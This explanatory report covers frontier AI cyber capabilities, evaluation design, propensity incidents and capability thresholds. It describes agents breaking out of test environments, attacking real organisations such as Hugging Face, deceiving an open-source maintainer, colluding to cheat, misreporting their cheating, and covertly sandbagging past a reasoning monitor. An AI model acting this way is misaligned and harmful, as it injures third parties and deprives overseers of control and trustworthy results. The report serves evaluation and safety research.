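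A fair test must also give the text version the accessibility tree. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the screen would include the benefit of access to a program that the agent could have operated without seeing it. The text version must also be able to send written messages to the same employees, or the measured benefit of speech would include the benefit of contacting people at all. Both versions need the same total budget, since screenshots use tokens.

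Comparing one text-only attack with one in which the agent can also use images, screens and speech would prove very little. If a model succeeded in 3 of 12 text-only runs, it would need to succeed in at least 9 of 12 runs with the added abilities for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The records should also show that the extra successes depended on something the agent saw or said. If it achieved them by typing ordinary commands, they were probably due to chance.

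Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a network attack. The tests in WebForge and those by Wang, Zhang and colleagues have the right design but cover ordinary computer work. HackWorld covers security but has no version without screenshots. Heiding and colleagues used both recordings and transcripts, the right comparison for testing the effect of a voice, but their participants were not defending anything.

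Zero Energy would be poorly suited to the experiment. It has no employees to telephone, and GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds there every time, so images, screens and speech couldn't raise its success rate. Irregular's CyScenarioBench would be a better choice because it has simulated employees and some recorded meetings. A tester could replace the recordings with transcripts and see whether the results changed.

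### Is text enough?

A sceptic would say that the experiment is hardly worth running, because administrators already manage servers, cloud services and network equipment through commands, and an intruder can do the same. The strongest results of 2026, from Zero Energy to the new browser flaws, came from work on code and networks. On this view, images, screens and speech matter mainly for deceiving people, and even that doesn't always require a voice, as the text-based social engineering in the AISI incident covered in the next section showed.

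Agents probably gain little from seeing the screen on most targets, and GPT-5.4's results with and without the screen fit this view. But evaluators have mostly chosen targets that an agent can reach by text, so success on those targets doesn't show how many others can't be reached that way. The most worrying gap in testing is visual control panels for physical equipment, because an intruder who can operate one could do physical damage.

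Voice phishing, or phishing by phone call, was the first way in for 11% of intrusions in 2025, compared with 6% for email phishing and 32% for software exploits, according to an annual incident report cited in Tech.co's *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"*. Some attackers call IT help desks to get around login protections. The figures cover voice phishing in general, so they don't show how many of the callers were AI.

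Exploits are about three times as common as calls, which supports the sceptic, but an average over all victims hides where a voice would matter most. Suppose an agent breaks in by text with probability $a$ and by telephone with probability $b$, and that the two are independent. Adding the telephone raises its chance of getting in by

$$(1-a)\,b$$

If an agent can break into a company by phone 10% of the time, adding calls to text-based attacks that work 80% of the time raises its chance of success by only 2 percentage points. Against a company with well-secured software, where text works 5% of the time, calls add 9.5 points and nearly triple the chance of a break-in. Voice is therefore most useful against organisations that have secured their software but not their help desk, and a test on an easy network would make it look almost worthless.

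## What an agent can do and what it chooses to do

An agent's *propensity* for an action is how likely it is to take that action in a given situation, if it is able to. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show that it can take over a network when a tester tells it to, but not how often it would attack something nobody had asked it to attack.

Let $q$ be the chance that an agent attempts an action outside its limits, and $c$ the chance that the attempt works. The chance that it oversteps successfully is

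$$q \times c$$

A newer model can be more dangerous than an older one even if it tries to overstep less often. To use invented numbers, suppose the older model tries in 10% of runs and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, so it oversteps successfully in 0.5% of runs. If the newer model tries in only 5% of runs but succeeds in 40% of those attempts, it oversteps successfully in 2% of runs, four times as often as the older model.

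Propensity also affects how far testers can trust a capability score. The score is too high if the agent took a shortcut that graders accepted as a solution, and too low if the agent held back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests undetected when evaluators pushed it to.

An agent can also overstep by mistake. Irregular gave an OpenAI model a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. But the test environment was connected to the internet, and the target's name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, according to OpenAI (2026). The site's owner suffers the same intrusion whether or not the model meant to overstep, but a case like this is poor evidence that the model would knowingly break a rule.

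### When a shortcut passes for a solution

Cheating can be hard to define in a hacking test because the agent is supposed to break into things. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that reaches the goal by a route the task should not permit. Examples include looking up the answer online and attacking a system that isn't the target. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

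AISI used a language model to search the records of its cyber tests for cheating, and found that all five models it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had attempted it. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher because the search can miss cases.

More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. AISI infers that how often a model cheats depends a good deal on the details of its training. That is plausible, but with only five models, a trend with capability would have been visible only if it were very strong.

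When asked, the models did not reliably report that they had cheated, and in less than half of cases they described what they had done as wrong. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Undetected cheating distorts hard tests the most. If an agent can honestly solve a share $g$ of the tasks, and cheats successfully on a share $h$ of the rest, its score is

$$g + (1-g)\,h$$

With $h$ at 10%, an agent that can honestly solve 90% of an easy test scores 91%, but one that can honestly solve only 5% of a hard test scores 14.5%, nearly three times its honest score. Evaluators rely on hard tests to compare the strongest models, so checking results matters most on those tests.

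*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 Cybench tasks. It concluded that agents routinely cheat on cyber benchmarks and that this inflates pass rates far beyond the agents' real ability. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of attempts. Newer models or stricter auditors may explain part of the difference, but it is a reason to distrust any Cybench score whose transcripts nobody has read.

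AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. Evaluators may not have time for this just before a model's release. Cheating has already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI test took action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test's limits on the live internet.

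| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused things that earlier ones had left in public. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent was one of those later agents. The difference suggests that Mythos 5 was more inclined to overstep, but the runs influenced each other too much to give a reliable rate for either model.

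All the agents were trying to solve the task. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer in writing. The maintainer refused. In other cases, agents targeted people's AI coding tools or invited other agents to cooperate. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

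AISI identified several contributing causes in its own set-up. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it to approach strangers. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the limits.

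The programmer Simon Willison thought the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters (Willison (2026)). His criticism of the test is fair, but the setup doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Internet access lets an agent deceive a stranger but doesn't give it a reason to. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour either, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

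The Mythos 5 agent seems to have wrongly thought that the open-source project was connected to the exercise, and AISI could not establish how far it understood that the people were real. If it took them for characters in a simulation, the incident is better evidence of bad judgement about what is real than of willingness to hurt anyone, though the maintainer would have needed the same caution either way.

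### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

A larger incident had already happened at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, during internal tests on the ExploitGym benchmark, its models had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and then broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. The incident mainly involved an internal research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The filters were off in this case too.

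OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack.

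Some of the other agents read the messages and refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. At least one hesitated, then went ahead because another agent told it to. A test of one agent working alone would not have measured that kind of influence.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides the strongest clue to the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that had no honest way to succeed seem to have kept looking for ways to cheat. Most had already obtained the answer by cheating but continued because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method.

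OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. Propensity, like capability, therefore depends on the whole system and not only on the model. The low rate in ChatGPT benefits ordinary users but gives little protection in a laboratory where researchers run the same model without that scaffold and those instructions.

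People also missed chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it no longer accepted that explanation, because experiments suggested that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

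The researchers restarted each model partway through the original run, in some cases after changing the evidence in front of it. Anthropic reports different results for the three models it studied in depth:

| Model | What it did in the incident | What happened when researchers reran it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't | Continued when the evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable |
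| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it | Attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised it |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised that the systems were real | Continued the attack in most reruns |

Opus 4.7 had mostly misjudged what it was allowed to do, which clearer instructions might prevent. Mythos 5 is more worrying, because better information changed its stated view of the risk but had little effect on its behaviour. The reruns showed that the internal model's decision to stop had probably been luck, so it is less reassuring than it first looked.

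Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. But propensity should be measured only over runs in which the agent had the opportunity to cause such an incident, and few of the runs searched can have combined a hacking task with unexpected internet access. When Anthropic recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

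### Is GPT-6 Astra better at staying within its limits?

OpenAI and AISI reached apparently opposite conclusions about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced the results of a test with decoys, which it had designed after the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI published its finding that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack targets software that the real target depends on.)

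The two tests differed in several ways:

| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest ExploitGym problems, some possibly unsolvable | Difficult cyber challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve |
| Forbidden target | Two services planted beside the task, with the answer inside | Open-source projects outside the exercise |
| Environment | A simulated copy of the benchmark environment | Other language models made up the result of every action |
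| Astra's unsanctioned attacks | None | 60 of 499 runs (12%) |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort | Less frequent in previous OpenAI models |

In the decoy test, the model had to infer that the planted services were off limits. The instructions in the 499 runs of AISI's simulation also didn't say whether the agent could use the internet. A clearer prohibition therefore can't explain Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's test.

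The kind of target is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Taking the answer from a decoy is plainly cheating, whereas attacking an outside project could look like a hard but legitimate way to solve the problem. A model may therefore have learned not to steal answers without learning not to attack outside projects. OpenAI says it did not create training exercises specifically to match the decoys, so Astra's score is some evidence that the model applies what it learned to new situations, though AISI's result suggests that it doesn't do so in all of them.

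Greater ability could also have raised Astra's rate in AISI's simulation, because a weaker model may not produce a plan for a supply-chain attack or may stop sooner. The simulation can't distinguish this effect from a greater willingness to overstep.

Astra may have known that it was being tested. It often considered that AISI's environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly judged that nobody could get hurt, the 12% would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour on the real internet. However, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly stated that its surroundings were simulated. AISI was still investigating how much such suspicions affected Astra when OpenAI published the model's system card.

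The same doubt applies to good behaviour, since Astra might have left the decoys alone because it suspected a trap. In a separate set of tests, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

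On 9 September, OpenAI revised its system card to say that a rate of zero in the decoy test does not show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. It added that two planted services in unusually hard puzzles are limited evidence about other tasks.

OpenAI's broader tests support that caution:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
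| Caused an unintended outcome in a workplace task, without a policy on when to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 73 of 54,218 tasks | 34 of 54,218 tasks |

Astra did better on all three, by factors of roughly two to six, but it still overstepped. The drop from 56% to zero therefore doesn't mean the problem is solved.

Both September results can be correct. Astra seems much less inclined than Sol to attack the equipment used to test it, and more inclined than earlier OpenAI models to attack outsiders when the internet appears to be open. AISI's test is more relevant to someone who plans to give Astra a difficult security task and an internet connection, though the test's artificial environment makes the exact rate doubtful. A better comparison would test both models in both situations with identical instructions, on a sealed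 network of real software that gives them fewer reasons to suspect a simulation.

### Safer tests

In AISI's simulation, Astra's unsanctioned attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly. Every evaluator should therefore state the limits of a task clearly. But at 2 in 500, a laboratory that ran the task 10,000 times would still expect about 40 attacks, so it also needs barriers that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

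After its own incident, AISI began building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and staff must now justify giving a test internet access. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, because in July its general security monitoring detected the problem only after it had happened. It is also adding checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route, which should remove one of the pressures behind both its own incident and OpenAI's.

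Anthropic and OpenAI made similar changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for agents trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken, instead of trying ever riskier alternatives.

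These precautions can make capability tests less realistic, because human attackers have the internet access that the agents on Zero Energy lacked. Evaluators can restore some realism by putting approved tools and reference material inside the sealed network.

Tests of propensity need a different design because they must give the agent an opportunity to overstep. Testers may have to leave a limit unstated or set a task with no honest solution, as OpenAI did with its decoys. They should do this only where the people and systems the agent can reach are simulated.

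## Capability thresholds and how a model is judged to have crossed one

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, written down in advance, that obliges a developer to add protections once a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It did not conclude that the model was at that level until weeks later, which is a different finding and needs different evidence.

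### From a score to a decision

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI has to write a report on its safeguards for such a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

The first step, deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, requires judgement. OpenAI sets pass marks for its biology tests, which it calls indicative thresholds. On one test of laboratory know-how, the mark was 80% and Astra scored 63%. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and a model that refuses may still know the answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the pass mark.

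OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in words and published no cutoff score for it. Its staff had to judge from benchmark scores and expert tests whether a model met the definition.

A developer doesn't need to be sure that a model is dangerous before protecting it. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the ability, $L$ the extra harm to expect if it does and the developer has done nothing, and $C$ the cost of the protections. Protecting the model is worthwhile if

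$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the harm would be 20 times the cost, a 5% chance is enough to justify acting. Nobody can estimate $L$ for cyberattacks with much confidence, so this comparison explains why a developer would act on a suspicion but can't be used to calculate exactly when to act.

### Showing that a model can, and that it can't

A verified success is much firmer evidence than a failure, which shows only that these testers, with this scaffold and budget, didn't get the model to complete the task. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

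Developers nevertheless relied on failures for years, because the models were weak and the argument was simple. Its formal version is an *inability argument*, which holds that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts it. This is a kind of *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

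In November 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI worked out what such an argument would look like for hacking. The template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*, has four steps:

1. State the objective, which is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. List the ways in which someone could use the model to do harm, and examine the easiest. In the worked example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and does it as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice".
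3. Choose tests that stand in for that scenario, such as CTF tasks, and find out how non-experts and apprentices score on them without the model.
4. Run the tests and show that the model can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

Goemans and colleagues reason that a model too weak for the easiest harmful scenario is probably too weak for the harder ones. Each step of the argument also needs a supporting claim, such as that the CTF tasks fairly represent attacks on real infrastructure. They list "defeaters", or ways such a claim could be false. For example, governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of scenarios may be incomplete, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly at. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on watching for them after release and withdrawing the model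 if necessary, but a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, though its creators suggest attaching probabilities in future. That would make a large difference. If an argument needs five independent premises and the developer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

The model might still be harmless if one premise failed, but the argument would no longer show it.

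### Why elicitation is the weakest premise

The premise that testers drew out the model's full ability is much harder for outsiders to check than a list of scenarios or a set of tasks, because it is a claim about everything anyone might try later. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to keep improving the prompts and tools, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), until the gains become small. They note that even then, a government might have a private collection of vulnerabilities that would be better training material than anything the evaluators have. AISI later found that some tasks were solvable only with 50 million tokens, so an evaluator could easily have stopped too early.

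A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that any current model could do this. Two years later, OpenAI tested Astra by telling it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

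Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it holds back on its own initiative. But an evaluator who uses Astra's failures as evidence of its limits now has to explain why they weren't deliberate. The template's main answer is fine-tuning, because a model trained on good solutions has difficulty hiding that it can produce them. Fine-tuning can fail if the example solutions are poor or suit a different approach from the one the model would take.

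The 2024 template is also dated in what it measures. Its example is about how much a model helps a human attacker, and it describes AI systems that attack on their own as speculative. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns that ability. Once a model has it, the developer can no longer rely on the inability argument and must instead argue that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm or that the model can be trusted not to. OpenAI made both arguments in its case for releasing Astra.

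### What "Critical" means

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

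A model is Critical if it meets either condition. Showing that a model is Critical is therefore easier than clearing it, which requires OpenAI to show that it meets neither.

"Many" is not given a number. It could mean a count, such as ten products, or a share of all the products a tester might choose. A model that could break 1% of hardened systems would fail most tests, but 1% of all such systems in the world is still a large number.

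"Hardened" is a matter of degree. A browser with its standard protections on is hardened compared with the same browser in a test build, and a company can protect it further by limiting what the browser can access. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a configuration, so it's unclear whether a product has to be "fully hardened", in Irregular's phrase, to count.

It is more sensible to read "without human intervention" as letting people start a run, supervise it for safety and check the result, but not supply ideas, than as excluding any run in which a person stepped in. OpenAI's experts stepped in once in the browser test, but they followed this rule. The rule preserves the important part of the condition, which is that the attacker wouldn't need to be an expert.

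The word "novel" makes the most difference. The first condition requires only the flaw to be new. The second requires a new strategy, which could mean a plan the model worked out for the target or a kind of attack nobody has seen before. Goemans and colleagues use "novel" in the latter sense, for attacks that don't resemble known ones. None of the published evidence on Astra shows such an attack, but much of it counts if OpenAI means a plan worked out for the target.

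In its public statements, OpenAI summarises the rating more loosely, as an ability to work across many "well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This summary omits the words "critical" and "of all severity levels", and "without a person guiding each step" would allow more human help than "without human intervention" does. The full definition is therefore the better one for testing the verdict.

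### Autonomy, uplift and harm

OpenAI's two conditions describe what the model can do by itself. They don't cover how much it helps a person or how much damage follows. OpenAI considers harm later, when it plans safeguards around scenarios such as a self-spreading exploit, the disruption of industrial control systems, or an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the critical level for cyber if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. An agent that is very good at hacking but adds little to what attackers can already do might fall below this threshold and above OpenAI's.

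The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines cyber risk by the harm that could result. It requires companies to assess the risk of large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including lower barriers for attackers and greater impact from their operations. The code doesn't set a specific level of capability, so companies that sign it define and justify their own levels.

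The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating, but set no formal threshold for it. The description covered both uplift (models that enhance attacks) and autonomy (models that automate them).

Companies revise these documents, sometimes in ways that change what crossing a threshold triggers. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe.

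### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, and announced it the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the Critical level. In the terms of the 2024 template, OpenAI's inability argument had failed, but the company had not yet argued that Astra had the ability.

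Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) dropped the distinction and reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", although the outlet's first story had got it right.

OpenAI responded to the suspicion by pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and tightening protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

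Some of OpenAI's delays that summer did not result from the Critical rating, and counting them would overstate the threshold's effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It cited the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, its results on newer flaws, and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. The company didn't say which of the two conditions it thought Astra had met. It said it considered the safeguards sufficient, and that only a small group of testers would get access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

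The release followed two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI had been building protections since early August, before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. If it had waited for proof, it would have had to release the model later or with weaker protections.

The restrictions mean that the model OpenAI rated differs a good deal from the one most customers can use. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed various security tasks with its ordinary safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, the configuration for vetted defenders:

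| Task | Ordinary safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for authorised testing | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test that covered arbitrary cyber work. These figures cover straightforward requests. OpenAI also tested attempts to get around the safeguards. In those tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, not counting the classifiers that watch its output. Four outside companies found no serious way around the whole system. OpenAI found some in its own searches and says it has dealt with them, but it expects that others exist.

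OpenAI accepts that the restrictions will also block some of defenders' legitimate work on fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Amelia Glaese and Fouad Matin of OpenAI briefed reporters on the rating.

### Does the evidence fit the wording?

The evidence on Astra comes from three testers, and each piece of it bears on only part of the definition.

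| Evidence | Tester | Condition | In favour | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on ExploitBench | OpenAI | Neither directly | Skill at building exploits | The flaws were already public |
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI | First | New flaws in hardened products, with no ideas from experts | Only two targets |
| 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges | Irregular | First | A wide range of real products | No success against a fully hardened target |
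| 59% average success on CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Second | Long attacks from start to finish | Simulated networks, modelled on past incidents |
| Every finished run on Zero Energy | AISI | Second | A broad goal and no planted route | A head start inside the network, and no defenders |

Neither OpenAI's results nor Irregular's clearly meet the first condition. The experts' two targets in OpenAI's tests were hardened, but two is hardly "many". Irregular recorded 86 successes, but none was against a fully hardened target. Irregular's failures don't invalidate OpenAI's successes, because breaking into a hardened browser even once shows that a model can do it. They do, however, make it harder to assume that the two successes are typical.

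The model succeeded widely on ordinary products and in both reported attempts on hardened ones. It is plausible to infer, though still only an inference, that it would probably succeed on many hardened products given enough time.

The second condition had less support when OpenAI made its decision. CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks, but Irregular derived its scenarios from real incidents, so they provide little evidence about novelty. Better evidence came on 1 December from AISI's range, where AISI reports that the models found attack paths that the range's designers hadn't intentionally placed. That fits the more modest meaning of "novel". But because of the set-up error, the attacks weren't fully "end-to-end", and the network was less "hardened" because AISI had turned off protections.

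Zero Energy also separated the models at the same point as OpenAI's scale, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never solved it. The agreement is encouraging because AISI didn't design the range to test OpenAI's scale, but it comes from only one network.

If the conditions are read strictly, the public evidence does not fully support either one. It is more than enough for "cannot rule out", and it makes "meets" more likely than not, especially as OpenAI regards its own tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. Rating Astra below Critical would have required arguing that it met neither condition, which nobody could do after the browser test.

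### Companies that mark their own work

OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the two hardened targets, ran the test and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. It has kept the full report on those safeguards internal. A company that judges its own model has a reason to find it safe enough to sell. Goemans and colleagues list this among the reasons their own template could fail, along with the strong incentives against taking a model off the market.

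In this case OpenAI gave its own model the more severe rating, which delayed the release and limited the product. That weakens the simplest form of the objection but doesn't refute it, because a frightening rating can also advertise a powerful model, as Schneier complained of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. OpenAI also decided in its own favour on the second, commercially decisive question of whether the safeguards were good enough.

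Outside testing partly addresses this. Irregular used its own challenges and reported a result that didn't fit the Critical rating, and OpenAI published that result in its system card. Irregular also concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". AISI, which has no product to sell, independently tested long attacks on its own range. But Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after customers got the model, and neither organization could have stopped the release.

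Testers can also check only what a model does, not what OpenAI meant by its threshold. The company hasn't said whether two products count as "many" or whether a browser in its standard configuration counts as "hardened". It could settle most of this before its next model by publishing how many targets would count as "many", how they will be configured and what help the experts may give, and by letting an outside tester choose the products.

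## Predicting what successor models will do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have crossed its Critical threshold. Few organisations can replace old systems or hire security staff in that time, so governments and companies also try to assess models that are unfinished or don't exist yet. They do this in four main ways.

| Method | What the forecaster does | What it assumes |
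|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Fits a line to the results of past models | Progress continues at the same rate and the tests stay comparable |
| Projecting from cheaper runs | Tests a model on small budgets and estimates its score on a large one | The curve keeps its shape beyond the tested budgets |
| Testing early versions | Tests a model while its developer is still training it | The finished model will resemble the early one |
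| Asking experts | Collects dated predictions, ideally with probabilities | Experts know something that the trend line leaves out |

### How fast the cyber horizon doubles

Forecasters mostly extend trends in the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, because it has grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon is $h_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it is

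$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated that $D$ was 8 months for the best models on its narrow cyber tasks. By February 2026, its estimate of $D$ for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024 and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Because this estimate relies on few models, AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that no single model was responsible for the trend, but not that the trend will last. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon performed well above both of AISI's trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

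Other groups have found similar doubling times. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, The Decoder reported. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) put the figure at about 3.6 months in November, for a 50% success rate on tasks that are largely software work.

These differences matter a lot over a year. AISI's estimate for the best models of mid-2026 was an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens. Starting from there:

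| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 5.7 hours |
| 5.0 months | AISI, slowest result with one model left out | 10.6 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 11.7 hours |
| 4.1 months | AISI, fastest result with one model left out | 15.2 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026, mostly software | 20 hours |

Over two years, the slowest rate gives 16 hours and the fastest gives about 200. AISI couldn't confirm the two highest one-year figures with its current tasks, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

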